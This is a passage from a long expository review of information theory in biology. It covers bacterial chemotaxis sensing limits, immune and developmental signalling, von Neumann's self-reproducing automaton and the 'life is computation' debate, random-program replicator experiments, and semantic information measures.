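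To measure the response, they attached 442 bacteria to glass so that the cells' movement could not alter the signal. They then raised and lowered the MeAsp concentration by 10%, ten times each. The bacteria carried a yellow fluorescent label on CheZ and a red one on CheY. When CheZ binds CheY-P, the yellow label passes energy to the red one, an effect called Förster resonance energy transfer (FRET). The colour of the emitted light therefore shows how active CheA is in each cell.

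They used the same method to record 262 cells for about 20 minutes in a constant concentration. CheA's activity still fluctuated, and the fluctuations typically lasted about 12 seconds.

For weak signals with approximately Gaussian statistics, these data are enough to calculate the information rate:

I = (1/4π) ∫ log₂( 1 + S(ω)|K(ω)|² / N(ω) ) dω.

At each frequency ω, S is the power of the signal, K is the strength of CheA's response and N is the power of the noise. The integral adds up the contributions of all frequencies. Because S is proportional to g², and log₂(1 + x) is nearly proportional to x when x is small, the information rate is proportional to g² in shallow gradients. The measured constant was 0.22 ± 0.03 bits per second for each mm⁻² of squared steepness.

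Finally, the team followed bacteria as they swam through a channel one millimetre wide with a steady gradient, collecting more than 10⁵ seconds of trajectories for each of four gradients. Drift speed was proportional to the gradient's steepness, rising by 4.30 micrometres per second for each mm⁻¹.

| | g = 0.1 per mm | g = 0.4 per mm |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in concentration over 1 mm | 10.5% | 49% |
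| Information rate at CheA | 0.0022 bits/s | 0.035 bits/s |
| Measured drift speed | 0.43 µm/s | 1.7 µm/s |
| As a share of run speed | 1.9% | 7.6% |
| Limit set by the information rate | 2.9% | 11.5% |

In the shallower gradient, a cell takes about seven and a half minutes to gather one bit. It climbs a millimetre in about 39 minutes and gathers about five bits on the way. In a gradient four times as steep, it gathers information 16 times as fast and climbs four times as fast. *E. coli* climbs at 0.66 ± 0.05 of the limit at both ends of the range, because the measured speed and the limit both grow in proportion to steepness.

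Tkačik and ten Wolde report that another group simulated the whole chemotaxis network and obtained an information rate that matched the experimental one. The network has 182 chemical reactions and about 20 parameters, nearly all of which biologists had already measured. Tkačik and ten Wolde also estimate that the machinery that copies the bacterium's DNA handles about 2,000 bits a second, hundreds of thousands of times the sensing rate. This comparison is a poor guide to how well the cell senses, because DNA is a stable template and the signal is a weak trend in a noisy environment.

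The figure of 0.66 means that most of the useful information at CheA affects how the cell swims. It would be lower if the motors ignored CheA or responded to it inappropriately. It does not measure whether CheA receives all the information it could. Fadelli (2022) reports in *Information processing constrains how E. coli bacteria navigate chemical gradients* that the team planned to study this next.

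### What the arriving molecules offer

Any cell that senses a chemical depends on molecules that happen to bump into it. Arrivals are random, so a sensor that counts N molecules on average will typically be off by about √N, and its relative error is about 1/√N. In 1977 the physicists Howard Berg and Edward Purcell worked out what this implies for a small detector. Tkačik and ten Wolde give the limit as

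(Δc/c)² ≳ 1/(D a c T),

where Δc is the error in the estimated concentration c, D is the diffusion constant of the molecule, a is the size of the detector and T is the time over which it averages. Amplifying the signal later does not help, because amplification enlarges the error too.

Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2025), in *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, used a detector with a radius of 60 nanometres, matching the size of the receptor cluster. At a concentration of one micromolar, about 120,000 molecules reach it every second. After one second of counting, the relative error is therefore about 0.3%. A cell swimming straight up the shallower gradient in the table encounters a 0.23% rise in concentration in that time, so the noise is about as large as the change the cell has to detect.

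Berg and Purcell assumed that a bacterium has to measure the change in concentration over a single run with an error smaller than the change itself, and they calculated how long a run must last to allow this. Real runs were only slightly longer than this minimum, so they concluded that the chemotaxis machinery is nearly optimal. Biophysicists widely accepted this conclusion for almost 50 years, although nobody had directly compared a bacterium's sensing with the physical limit.

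Mattingly and colleagues made the comparison with aspartate, the attractant to which *E. coli* is most sensitive. They calculated how much information the arriving molecules provide about the current signal, and how much of it CheA's activity retains. The fraction that survives is approximately

1 / (1 + √(γᵣ/γₐ))²,

where γᵣ is the signal-to-noise ratio of the arriving molecules and γₐ is that of CheA's activity. At one micromolar, γᵣ is about 50 times γₐ, so between 1% and 2% survives. Mattingly and colleagues report 1.4% for very shallow gradients, and less at the lower and higher concentrations they tested. Even cells at the 95th percentile of the population would be only about five times closer to the physical limit.

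The experiments could not detect fluctuations in CheA's activity faster than the binding of CheY to CheZ. For these, the team assumed the lowest noise that random arrivals allow. This assumption favours the bacterium, so the true fraction may be even lower. The fraction rises to about 10% at a steepness of 0.4 per millimetre, because arriving molecules can provide little further information once the signal is strong, and even a poor sensor does fairly well.

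The newer result is consistent with the older one, because the chemotaxis pathway loses most of the information that arrives at the receptors, then uses most of what is left. But multiplying 1.4% by 0.66 does not give an overall efficiency, since the 2021 rate also included information about past signals, which does not help a cell climb a gradient.

Berg and Purcell wrongly assumed that a cell must decide correctly on every run. A bacterium's progress adds up over many runs, so it climbs the gradient on average even if single decisions are unreliable. In the notation above, their condition is that γᵣ exceeds 16/3. Mattingly and colleagues found that simulated bacteria still climbed a gradient so shallow that γᵣ was only 0.15.

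The team also reconsidered a marine bacterium, *Vibrio ordalii*, which an earlier study had placed within a factor of about six of the physical limit. That study assumed that the cell starts a fresh estimate every 0.1 seconds, but the signal stays correlated for about 0.45 seconds, and an ideal sensor could average over that time. Correcting this moves the limit about 90 times further away.

Nobody knows why *E. coli* loses so much information. The pathway has to work across a wide range of concentrations and amplify weak signals enough to overcome noise in the motors. The receptor cluster also has to handle several kinds of nutrient, which weakens its response to each one. A better sensor might use more energy or material than its benefits justify. Laboratory strains may not need one, because researchers have long selected them in experiments where a migrating population creates much steeper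 gradients. Mattingly and colleagues propose checking whether any single cell comes close to the physical limit. If one did, the chemistry would not prevent good sensing, and competing demands or the energy and material required would be a better explanation.

### Whether poor sensing means poor navigation

If drift speed grows with the square root of information, a cell that kept all the available information would climb about eight times as fast as *E. coli* in the shallowest gradients, and about three times as fast where *E. coli* keeps 10%. Simulated ideal cells were indeed much faster.

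Endres (2026), in *Robust chemotaxis beyond sensing limits*, argues that low information efficiency need not mean poor performance. In his minimal model, a bacterium picks a new direction at random after each tumble, and only the length of the run depends on the signal. If θ is the angle between the run and the uphill direction, the average run lasts

τ₀ [ 1 + α(g + ε) cos θ ],

where τ₀ is the run time without a gradient, α is the strength of the response and ε is a random error in the perceived gradient. The error makes some runs too long and others too short. Because it is zero on average, it cancels out, and the drift speed is αg/2 times the run speed whether the error is large or small.

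Endres contrasts this with the slime mould *Dictyostelium*, whose larger cells choose a direction by comparing concentrations across their bodies. An error in the estimate sends the cell the wrong way, and nothing cancels it. Accordingly, measurements of how accurately *Dictyostelium* moves fall on a single curve when plotted against the signal-to-noise ratio. The drift of *E. coli* does not follow such a curve. Where its receptors respond to relative changes in concentration, drift depends on the steepness of the gradient and hardly at all on the concentration itself, even though arrival noise is relatively weaker at higher concentrations because more molecules arrive.

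Endres acknowledges two possible explanations for that pattern. Either noise inside the cell is so large that arrival noise no longer matters, as Mattingly and colleagues hold, or the strategy is robust to both kinds of noise. Endres prefers robustness and cites a study in which chemotactic drift varied by only a few percent across widely differing noise levels. He limits the cancellation argument to shallow gradients and to errors that are independent of the cell's direction. Slow fluctuations, such as those the FRET experiments found, might violate the second condition.

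The cancellation also depends on keeping α fixed. A cell with a cleaner signal could respond more strongly, but a noisy cell that raised α would amplify its errors until they dominated its tumbling. Endres's model explains why *E. coli* can climb a gradient with such a poor sensor, but it does not show that a better sensor would be useless. He suggests testing both explanations by varying the noise outside and inside the cell separately and measuring the drift.

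### An immune signal

The same mathematics applies to cells that do not swim. Tumour necrosis factor (TNF) is a protein that immune cells release during inflammation. When it binds to a cell, the protein NF-κB moves into the nucleus and switches on genes. In 2011 Raymond Cheong and colleagues exposed cells to different doses of TNF and measured the NF-κB in each cell's nucleus about 30 minutes later. According to Tkačik and ten Wolde's review, the NF-κB level carried about 0.9 bits of information about the dose, which is barely enough to tell whether TNF is present and not enough to tell a moderate dose from a high one.

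Cheong and colleagues also tested whether a cell could get more information by using two of the proteins that respond to TNF. The total rose only to about 1 bit. This fits a model in which both signals pass through the same early step, so they share its noise and the second adds little. Negative feedback, in which the response suppresses itself, reduced the noise but also narrowed the range of responses, and the cells gained no information overall. Much of the noise came from lasting differences between cells, which one cell cannot remove by averaging its own response over time.

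Later experiments followed each cell's response over time instead of measuring it once. Jangir Selimkhanov and colleagues found that the full course of the response carries about 1.5 bits, enough to distinguish nearly three doses, up from about two with a single measurement. A cell with unusually many receptors may react as strongly to a low dose as an average cell does to a high one, and a single measurement cannot distinguish the two cases. The shape of the response over time may reveal both the dose and the cell's sensitivity.

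Experiments on yeast under stress gave similar figures. One gene-regulating protein carried less than a bit at a single moment and about 1.5 bits over time. Six such proteins together carried roughly 2.5 bits about the kind and severity of stress.

These larger figures measure the information available to the rest of the cell. To use it, the cell needs a mechanism that responds to the time course and not just to the level at one moment. Some evidence for such a mechanism comes from yeast. Anders Hansen and Erin O'Shea found that the genes controlled by Msn2, one of the stress proteins, receive 1 to 1.5 bits from the timing and strength of its movements into the nucleus. That is roughly as much information as Msn2 carries about the stress.

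### Position in a fly embryo

The cells of a developing embryo have the same genes, but they have to become different body parts depending on where they are. In 1969 the biologist Lewis Wolpert introduced the term positional information for the information a cell uses to determine its location. Julien Dubuis and colleagues later defined it precisely in the fruit fly, as the mutual information between a nucleus's position along the embryo and the activity of certain genes there.

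About two hours after fertilisation, a fruit fly embryo is half a millimetre long and has about 6,000 nuclei near its surface. Gradients of molecules supplied by the mother run along the embryo and control four genes, called gap genes, each active in its own pattern of bands. Measurements in many embryos show that each gap gene carries about 2 bits of information. Biologists used to describe these genes as on/off switches, which can carry at most 1 bit each.

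Together, the four carry 4.3 ± 0.1 bits. This is less than the sum of 2 bits each because some of their information is the same. If errors in position follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, expressed as a fraction of the embryo's length, the information is log₂(1/(σ√(2πe))). An error of 1.2% then corresponds to 4.3 bits. This error is in line with Tkačik and ten Wolde's figure of about 1% for how accurately a nucleus could locate itself, and it is nearly the same everywhere along the embryo.

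The embryo has about 60 rows of cells along its length, so identifying every row without mistakes would take log₂ 60, or 5.9 bits. The missing 1.6 bits may come from neighbouring nuclei, whose random variations in gene activity are correlated.

There is good evidence that the embryo uses this information. Researchers worked out which position each combination of gap-gene activity indicates in normal embryos. They then measured gap-gene activity in mutants and used the same rule, without adjusting it, to correctly predict where later features would appear.

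### Choosing the input and the output

Tkačik and ten Wolde point out that researchers must label some molecules in a reaction network as inputs and others as outputs before they can calculate how much information it transmits. The result depends on these choices. For the same cells and the same protein, measuring the response once gives 0.9 bits, while following it over time gives 1.5 bits. If the output is the fraction of a tissue's cells that respond, averaging over many cells reduces the noise further, so the tissue can respond in a graded way even though each cell is unreliable.

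The amount of information measured also depends on how often each input occurs. In the TNF experiments, the researchers set the doses, and nobody knows how often each dose occurs in a living animal. In the fly embryo, the mother sets the distribution of inputs, and experimenters can measure it. For the link from the maternal protein Bicoid to the gap gene *hunchback*, the measured information was 1.5 bits and the channel capacity was 1.7 bits, so the embryo uses almost all of the link's capacity.

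Once researchers have fixed the input, the output and the conditions, the number of bits is a fact about the cell that they can use to refute claims about what it does. A bacterium that gathers 0.0022 bits per second cannot be working out on every run whether it is heading uphill, and a gap gene that carries 2 bits is not a simple on/off switch. By the data-processing inequality, later steps in the same pathway cannot carry more information about the input than the measured output does. Showing that the cell uses the information requires further evidence, such as the climbing speeds of *E. coli* or the mutant flies.

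Using climbing speed to measure performance is also a choice. *E. coli* probably also benefits from staying where nutrients are most concentrated, and a response that suits one task may not suit the other. A rate in bits per second also doesn't measure what sugar means to a bacterium that has to keep rebuilding itself. An experimenter could correctly calculate the mutual information between the cell's temperature and its level of CheY-P, but the result would explain little about how the cell feeds. Researchers study attractants and swimming because experiments growing bacteria, rather than measurements of information, have shown that chemotaxis helps bacteria outgrow their competitors where nutrients are patchy.

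## Reproduction from a stored description, and the claim that life is computation

A dividing cell has to pass on whatever its offspring need to become cells like itself. In the 1940s, several years before anyone knew the structure of DNA, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could do the same. His design is now the basis for one of the main arguments that living things are computers.

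### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

Turing had shown that one "universal" machine can imitate any other, step by step, by reading a description of it from its tape. Von Neumann (1951), in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, pointed out that Turing's machines produce only marked tape, whereas reproduction needs a machine that produces machines. He imagined a machine that assembles parts floating in a reservoir, which holds large numbers of about a dozen elementary kinds.

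The machine has three working parts. The constructor, A, reads a description of any machine and builds that machine. The copier, B, duplicates any description. The controller, C, runs the other two in order. Von Neumann called the combination D and supplied it with a description of D. C first has A build a new D from the description. It then has B copy the description, places the copy inside the new D and releases the new machine, which can reproduce in the same way.

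The machine therefore uses the description twice, once as instructions and once as an object to copy. Copying alone would produce a second description with nothing to carry it out, and building alone would produce offspring that had no description and could not reproduce. A could not do both jobs by building a new description along with the new machine, because the description would then have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on without end. B avoids this regress because it copies the marks without interpreting them. According to Binghamton University's lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, B has to make three copies if copying destroys the original and building uses up a copy: one for A to read, one for the offspring and one for the parent to keep.

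The copier B duplicates the description without interpreting it, so it passes on any change, which also makes heredity possible. Von Neumann expected most changes to be fatal. But a description can include an extra product, F, which he compared to an enzyme. A change in the part about F alters the product and leaves the machine able to reproduce. He concluded that machines below some threshold of complication can make only things simpler than themselves, while machines above it can make things as complicated as themselves or more so.

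Von Neumann later moved the design to a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all update at the same time, each based on its own state and those of its neighbours. Umberto Pesavento and Renato Nobili first ran a version in 1994, with slightly extended rules. Pesavento (1995) explains in *An Implementation of von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine* how the machine switches between the two uses of the tape. In the copying phase, it copies the tape bit by bit. In the building phase, it reads five bits at a time. Most groups of five set the state of one cell in the new machine, and a few move the building arm. The group 11011 switches the machine to its next phase.

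### The counterparts in a cell

| Part | What it does | Closest counterpart in a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Constructor (A) | Builds a machine from a description | Ribosomes, which build proteins |
| Copier (B) | Duplicates the description without interpreting it | DNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies DNA |
| Controller (C) | Starts each step and releases the offspring | Proteins that time DNA copying and cell division |
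| Description | Specifies A, B and C | DNA |

Polymerase matches the copier very well because it pairs each base with its partner whether or not the sequence codes for anything. Ribosomes, by contrast, use the sequence as instructions, working from RNA transcripts of the genes.

Von Neumann's constructor fits living cells less well. The description it works from is complete, but he suspected that a natural gene contains "only general pointers, general cues". DNA specifies a cell's proteins and RNA molecules but includes no plan of where each one goes. A growing cell extends its existing membrane rather than building a new one from a description. Ribosomes make only proteins, but they consist largely of RNA that the cell transcribes from DNA and never translates.

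### From the design to the claim that life is computation

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, argues in *Origins*, a chapter of his book *What Is Intelligence?* (2025), that DNA is literally a program. A crystal can grow by acting as a template, but a machine with internal parts cannot reproduce that way, so it needs a stored description. Agüera y Arcas argues that anything that follows stored instructions in a loop, and does different things depending on what it reads, is a Turing machine. A ribosome, for example, adds the amino acid arginine when it reaches the triplet CGA and stops when it reaches UAG.

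Random disturbances eventually degrade anything passive, so the patterns that last longest are those that build, repair or reproduce themselves. Agüera y Arcas calls this kind of persistence dynamic stability, and he holds that it requires code that can read and write code. Because different materials can carry out the same computation, he does not think life has to be chemical. He defines life as "self-modifying computronium arising from selection for dynamic stability", where computronium is any medium organised to compute.

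He put the point more strongly in an interview with Cashin-Garbutt (2025), *Could computation connect the origins of life and intelligence?*, where he called von Neumann's result essentially "a mathematical proof" that anything that replicates has to be a computer. In *Survival*, another chapter of the book, he writes that evolution can be open-ended only with a von Neumann constructor, and that any such constructor must be a complete Turing machine.

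This version of the informational view makes a stronger claim than that of Farnsworth and colleagues, who counted any logical combination of information as computation. It also has an answer to the triviality objection, because rocks and whirlpools follow no stored instructions.

### Replicators from random bytes

If life is computation, one might expect replicators to appear without a designer wherever computation is possible. Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, tested this with a soup of 131,072 short programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. Their language, BFF, has ten instructions. Four move two heads along the string, two add one to a byte or subtract one from it, two copy a byte from one head's position to the other's, and two form loops. The other 246 byte values do nothing when executed.

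The computer repeatedly picks two strings at random, joins them end to end, runs the result as one program, separates the halves and returns them to the soup. Programs and data share the same string, so a program can overwrite itself or its partner. The researchers did not set a goal for the programs or reward any behavior.

To detect replicators, they compared the entropy of the soup's individual bytes with the soup's compressed size per byte. The two are about equal for random bytes. If many copies of one varied string fill the soup, the bytes still vary but the soup compresses well, so its compressed size per byte falls far below the entropy.

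Of 1,000 runs, 40% showed this jump within 16,000 rounds. One replicator consisted of 16 instructions after the researchers removed the inactive bytes. Its loop moves the writing head left, copies one byte and moves the reading head right, which writes the program backwards onto its neighbour. The backward copy works just as well because the program is a palindrome.

Several controls tested where the replicators came from:

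- **Random mutation.** By default the computer also changed bytes at random, at a rate of 0.024%. Without these changes, the jump occurred about as often. With no mutation and a fixed sequence of pairings, it occurred in about half the runs.
- **Luck at the start.** In runs of only 128 rounds, which is long enough for a replicator to take over, the jump occurred 3 times in 1,000.
- **Early loss.** When the researchers added one hand-written replicator to the soup, it took over within 128 rounds in 22% of runs. If naturally occurring replicators do about as well, only 1% or 2% of the random soups contained one at the start.

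Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arise mainly because programs modify themselves and one another. A later paper by members of the same team, *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), weakens this conclusion. The researchers tested for replicators directly by running a program against random partners for five generations and checking that its bytes survived. In a variant of the language, interacting programs produced the first replicator after about 5 million tested programs, while drawing random strings took 29 million. But when the researchers made about half the bytes useful, random strings took only 94,000, about 53 times fewer than interaction.

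That comparison favours random search, because the researchers knew which bytes were useful. Interaction had to make those bytes more common in the soup without help, and it beat uninformed guessing by a factor of six. But Knierim and colleagues conclude that interaction in BFF is not an unusually powerful way to find replicators. They also tested the book's claim that complex replicators arise when simpler ones merge, by cancelling any interaction that joined copied fragments beyond a set limit. Replicators still appeared, somewhat more slowly under the strictest limits, but they no longer took over the soup. Merging therefore seems to matter for the spread of replicators but not for their origin.

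Replicators also appeared in versions of the programming language Forth and in simulations of the Z80, a real processor from the 1970s. They did not appear in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction that can compute anything a Turing machine can. The shortest replicator the researchers could write in SUBLEQ took 60 bytes, and the shortest in a variant of the language took 25. Both spread when planted, but neither arose on its own in billions of executions. Agüera y Arcas writes in the book that life needs little more than an environment capable of computation, some randomness and enough time. The SUBLEQ result suggests that "enough time" could be very long, since how soon replicators appear probably depends on how short the simplest one is.

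### Whether constructing is computing

Von Neumann called Turing's automata "purely computing machines" and described his own project as broadening Turing's. According to Pesavento, von Neumann showed that his grid could contain a Turing machine, but also that a universal constructor does not need one. The constructor restores each bit of the tape after reading it, whereas a Turing machine uses its tape as working memory.

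*Survival* states that a constructor is necessarily a full Turing machine, but a universal constructor's ability to build a computer from the right description is different from being one. It does compute in a weaker sense, since it follows fixed rules and changes state according to what it reads. A ribosome does the same with a table of 64 entries. Farnsworth and colleagues call this fixed computing.

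Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025) show in *Self-replication and Computational Universality* that self-replication and the ability to run any computation can each occur without the other. The computer scientist Christopher Langton designed a loop of 86 cells that reproduces from a stored description but cannot perform arbitrary computations. Some later patterns have no separate description and reproduce by inspecting their own structure. Cotler and colleagues constructed a cellular automaton that can run any computation but cannot support nontrivial self-replication. It contains moving "heads" that each act as a Turing machine, and a head halts if it comes close to another head or enters cells that another has marked. A head can copy stretches of tape, but it cannot make or recruit another head.

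Agüera y Arcas could answer that Langton's loop cannot build anything much different from itself, whereas his claim concerns open-ended evolution. That answer is reasonable, but it gives up the claim that all replication requires a computer. He also concedes in a note that he used "a bit of poetic license" in equating the ribosome with von Neumann's constructor. The ribosome cannot carry out recursion, in which a procedure calls itself, and he regards it as one part of a larger, distributed constructor. The case for a general-purpose computer in the cell therefore rests on gene regulation and development rather than the ribosome, and von Neumann's design alone does not establish it.

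The soup of byte strings has a related limitation. Cotler and colleagues point out that in such systems the interpreter, the software that executes the instructions, does the constructing. A BFF program only has to copy a string of bytes, not build a new interpreter, because the existing interpreter will run any string. The replicators thus resemble von Neumann's copier without his constructor, although Agüera y Arcas told Cashin-Garbutt that they were of the von Neumann kind.

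BFF's instruction set includes a single step that copies any chosen unit from one place to another. The laws of chemistry include no such step, which weakens the possible reply that every replicator relies on laws that exist independently of it, as ribosomes rely on chemistry. Everything that happens in the soup is also computation by design. The experiment is good evidence that replicators can arise without selection for a goal, but it cannot show whether chemical life is computation.

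### Living things that do not reproduce

Von Neumann's design explains reproduction, but defining life by the capacity to reproduce would exclude mules, which are almost always sterile, and worker bees, most of which never breed. A common response is to apply the definition to populations or lineages instead of individuals. This accounts for the mule's ancestry but doesn't explain what makes the mule itself alive.

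Agüera y Arcas uses the mule, which is alive but usually sterile, as a counterexample to textbook definitions of life that require reproduction. His own definition instead requires dynamic stability, which an organism can achieve by repairing itself. A mule's cells divide, its ribosomes build proteins from instructions encoded in its DNA, and its wounds heal. On this view, the constructor that built the animal keeps running for as long as it lives.

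The reply saves the definition but weakens the argument for it. Von Neumann showed how a machine can reproduce using a stored description, but it does not follow that a system needs one to maintain itself. A human red blood cell loses its nucleus and ribosomes as it matures, then maintains itself for about four months without them. Agüera y Arcas describes a possible origin of life in undersea vents, where loops of chemical reactions would have sustained themselves before there were genes. He also counts the Earth as alive, although the planet as a whole has no description to copy. Self-maintenance without a stored description may still be computation, but showing that takes a different argument. Maturana and Varela's theory of autopoiesis starts with self-maintenance and treats reproduction as secondary, since a system has to exist before it can reproduce.

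### What genes carry information about

Calling DNA a program implies that its sequences stand for something. In Shannon's sense, they carry information about any traits they correlate with, but so do many other things. Paul Griffiths and Russell Gray made this point in 1994 in support of developmental systems theory, which holds that an organism develops from a set of interacting resources, of which genes are one. In many turtles, for example, nest temperature determines the sex of the hatchlings. Among genetically identical eggs kept at different temperatures, sex would carry up to 1 bit of information about temperature and none about genes. If correlation is enough for a gene to code for a trait, then temperature codes for sex.

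The evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith argued in 2000 that genes carry information in a stronger sense than correlation. Natural selection favoured particular sequences because of their effects, and it also shaped the machinery that responds to them. He compared this to an engineer who develops a program by testing variants and keeping the best. The temperature of a particular nest also affects development, but natural selection did not favour it for that effect. His account also allows for error, which correlation does not. A mutated gene can fail to do what its predecessors were selected to do.

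Selection alone seems too weak to provide meaning, however, because legs evolved for walking but carry no message about it. Maynard Smith therefore also stressed that molecular signals are often arbitrary, meaning that chemistry does not dictate which form has which effect. The genetic code is arbitrary in this way because adaptor molecules connect each triplet to its amino acid, and different adaptors would give a different code. Griffiths objected that the selection criterion also covers inherited factors other than DNA sequences, such as chemical marks on DNA. Maynard Smith's account can accept this, but then genes are not the only carriers of such information.

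The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, also writing in 2000, argued more narrowly that genes code only for the order of amino acids in proteins. Biologists can write down a table matching triplets to amino acids, and the ribosome builds proteins according to it. No comparable table connects triplets to the shape of a nose or the risk of diabetes. Once the chain of amino acids exists, it folds and interacts with other molecules by ordinary chemistry. Calling something a gene "for" a trait can still be useful, but it means that the gene makes a difference to the trait, not that the gene encodes it.

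Godfrey-Smith's restriction is the most convincing of these positions because it applies the idea of a code to genes only where someone can state the code and identify the mechanism that uses it. It also limits how far DNA can be a program for an organism, since a list of proteins is much less than the complete description that von Neumann's constructor needs.

The developmental systems view leaves open how much information each cause carries. Temperature and genes may both carry information, but not in equal amounts. A turtle egg's temperature selects between two outcomes, while a gene for a chain of 100 amino acids selects one of 20¹⁰⁰ possible chains, which amounts to about 432 bits. In 2015, Griffiths and several colleagues addressed this question by measuring a cause's specificity as the mutual information between interventions on the cause and the resulting effects. Genes score highly,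 but other factors can matter too. In animals and plants, cells often cut and rejoin an RNA transcript in different ways. The fruit fly gene *Dscam* can give rise to 38,016 different proteins this way, so whatever determines the choice among them could contribute up to about 15 bits.

### A description and its reader

The meaning of a genetic or program sequence depends on the system that reads it. In most cells the triplet UGA ends a protein, but in human mitochondria, which have their own ribosomes and adaptor molecules, it adds the amino acid tryptophan. In BFF, the character + is an instruction to add one. Computers usually store + as byte 43, and a Z80 processor executes that byte as an instruction to subtract one.

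Over generations, the reader also comes from the description, because DNA contains the genes for the parts of the ribosome, but no cell starts from DNA alone. In von Neumann's scheme, D has to exist before its description can be used, and every new D comes from an earlier one. In 2010 researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute put a synthetic copy of one bacterium's genome into cells of a related species. The recipient cells' ribosomes made the first proteins from it, and after enough divisions the descendants had the proteins that the new genome specified. The genome determined what kind of cell resulted, but it needed a working cell to read it.

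## Which information matters to an organism

Mutual information counts both the correlations that help a swimming *E. coli* find food and those that make no difference to it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, proposed a way to separate the two. They call any statistical correlation between a system and its environment syntactic information, and they call the part that the system needs in order to keep existing semantic information. To find the semantic part, one breaks the correlations and checks whether the system becomes less able to keep existing.

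Kolchinsky and Wolpert wanted a measure of meaningful information that depends only on how a system and its environment behave now. Two older approaches did not suit this purpose. Economists and engineers usually assume a goal, such as a trader's profit, and count the information that helps to achieve it, but that information has meaning for whoever assigned the goal. Many philosophers of biology appeal to natural selection, as Maynard Smith did for genes. On their view, a small black spot in a frog's field of vision means a fly because snapping at such spots fed the frog's ancestors. This account makes meaning depend on the past, and it does not cover systems that did not evolve by natural selection, such as a newly synthesised protocell.

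### Scrambling the correlations

An analyst first divides the world into a system X and an environment Y, chooses a joint starting distribution p(x₀, y₀), and picks a time span τ. The system and environment then run until time τ, when the analyst measures the system's viability. Kolchinsky and Wolpert define viability as negative entropy:

V = −S(X_τ) = Σ p(x_τ) log₂ p(x_τ),

where S is Shannon's entropy and the sum covers every state the system could be in at time τ. Viability is high if the system reliably ends up in a narrow range of states, as a living body does, and low if it could be in almost any state, like dust.

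The analyst then repeats the run from a scrambled start. Each part has the same probabilities as before, but the correlation between them is gone:

p_full(x₀, y₀) = p(x₀) p(y₀).

The value of the information is the viability that the system loses:

ΔV = V_actual − V_scrambled = S(X_τ, scrambled) − S(X_τ, actual).

Kolchinsky and Wolpert give three examples. In the first, many birds have each hidden food in a forest and remember where. Scrambling the information amounts to moving the birds to random forests. Their memories no longer match the hiding places and more birds starve within a year, so the information has a high value. The value is close to zero for rocks, because they crumble no faster when swapped between fields. It is also close to zero for hurricanes, because those moved to other stretches of warm ocean under cool air are about as strong an hour later as they would have been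 anyway.

ΔV measures how much the correlations matter in total but does not identify which ones matter. A system might have 1,001 bits of information about its environment, of which only one, about which of two places contains food, affects its survival. To find that bit, the analyst scrambles the correlations partially. A function φ sorts the environment's states into groups, and the intervention removes the system's ability to distinguish states within a group:

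p_φ(x₀ | y₀) = p(x₀ | φ(y₀)).

The amount of semantic information is the least information that preserves viability:

I_sem = min I_φ(X₀;Y₀) over all φ for which V_φ = V_actual.

In a small computer model, food lies in one of five places in a row, and an agent starts in the middle knowing exactly where the food is, which gives it log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, of information. It can eat food up to one place away, so it can eat at once if the food is in any of the middle three places. To survive, it only needs to know whether the food is at the left end, in the middle three places or at the right end. These have probabilities 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5, so the distinction takes 1.37 bits. The other 0.95 bits don't affect its survival. The method also assigns a content to each state of the agent. If the agent's memory points to the second place, the content is that the food is equally likely to be in the second,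 third or fourth place, because telling these places apart doesn't help the agent survive.

In the scrambled runs, about a quarter of the agents never reach the food and starve. The value of the information is 22.1 bits, but this figure depends heavily on the modellers' assumption that a dead agent has 100 bits of internal entropy and a living one has none. The 1.37 bits do not depend on that assumption.

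Kolchinsky and Wolpert also simulated an agent that moves away from where it believes the food to be. Its information has a value of −13.7 bits, yet it still has 1.37 bits of semantic information. The amount of semantic information therefore includes any correlation that affects survival, whether it helps or harms, and only the sign of ΔV shows whether the agent benefits. Kolchinsky and Wolpert regard this as an advantage, since a theory of meaning should allow for mistakes. In a compatible result, LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026), in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, constructed simple controllers with identical information profiles and opposite outcomes. They also proved that good regulation requires information about disturbances that are unpredictable, require different responses and have no other causal route to the output, though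 having this information does not guarantee good regulation.

A bit of information can bring a system far more energy than it takes to acquire. Kolchinsky and Wolpert imagine a system that has time to visit only one of two places, one of which holds a hamburger containing a million joules of energy. Learning which place it is takes at least Landauer's minimum of work, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Without that bit, the system misses the hamburger half the time and gets half a million fewer joules on average.

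All these examples concern information that the system has at the start. A bacterium keeps gathering more, so Kolchinsky and Wolpert defined a second version that scrambles the transfer entropy from the environment to the system,

Σ I(X_{t+1}; Y_t | X_t),

summed over the time steps. The starting distribution stays the same, but at each step the system can respond only to φ(y_t). At a workshop covered in *Foundations of Future Communication Systems* (2026), the engineer Maurizio Magarini reported applying the framework to bacterial chemotaxis. The best survival did not require the greatest mutual information, and viability was more closely related to transfer entropy. This fits Mattingly and colleagues' choice of transfer entropy for measuring how much a swimming bacterium senses.

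### How precise a forager's sensor has to be

*Semantic Information in a Model of Resource Gathering Agents* (Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, 2023) applies the method to a simulated forager on a flat surface where pieces of food appear at random and decay. The forager moves in a straight line at constant speed and burns fuel at a constant rate. It collects any food within a distance r and detects food within a larger distance R. When it detects a piece, it turns towards the food and keeps that heading until it collects something. It dies when it runs out of fuel. The paper measures viability as average lifetime, not entropy, and expresses it as a multiple of the time a full tank lasts.

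They scrambled the forager's information by adding a random error to each turn. At noise level η, the heading is equally likely to be anywhere within 180° × η on either side of the food. The sensor is perfect if η is 0 and useless if η is 1. Each detection provides

log₂(1/η)

bits about the food's direction, so halving the range of possible errors adds one bit. The team simulated 10,000 foragers at each of 200 noise levels, all starting with half a tank.

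Lifetime hardly changed as the noise increased, until a critical level beyond which it fell steeply. The reason is geometric. A forager collects a piece of food if its path passes within r of it. For food at the edge of its detection range, this allows an error of up to arcsin(r/R), so the critical noise level is

η_c = (1/π) arcsin(r/R).

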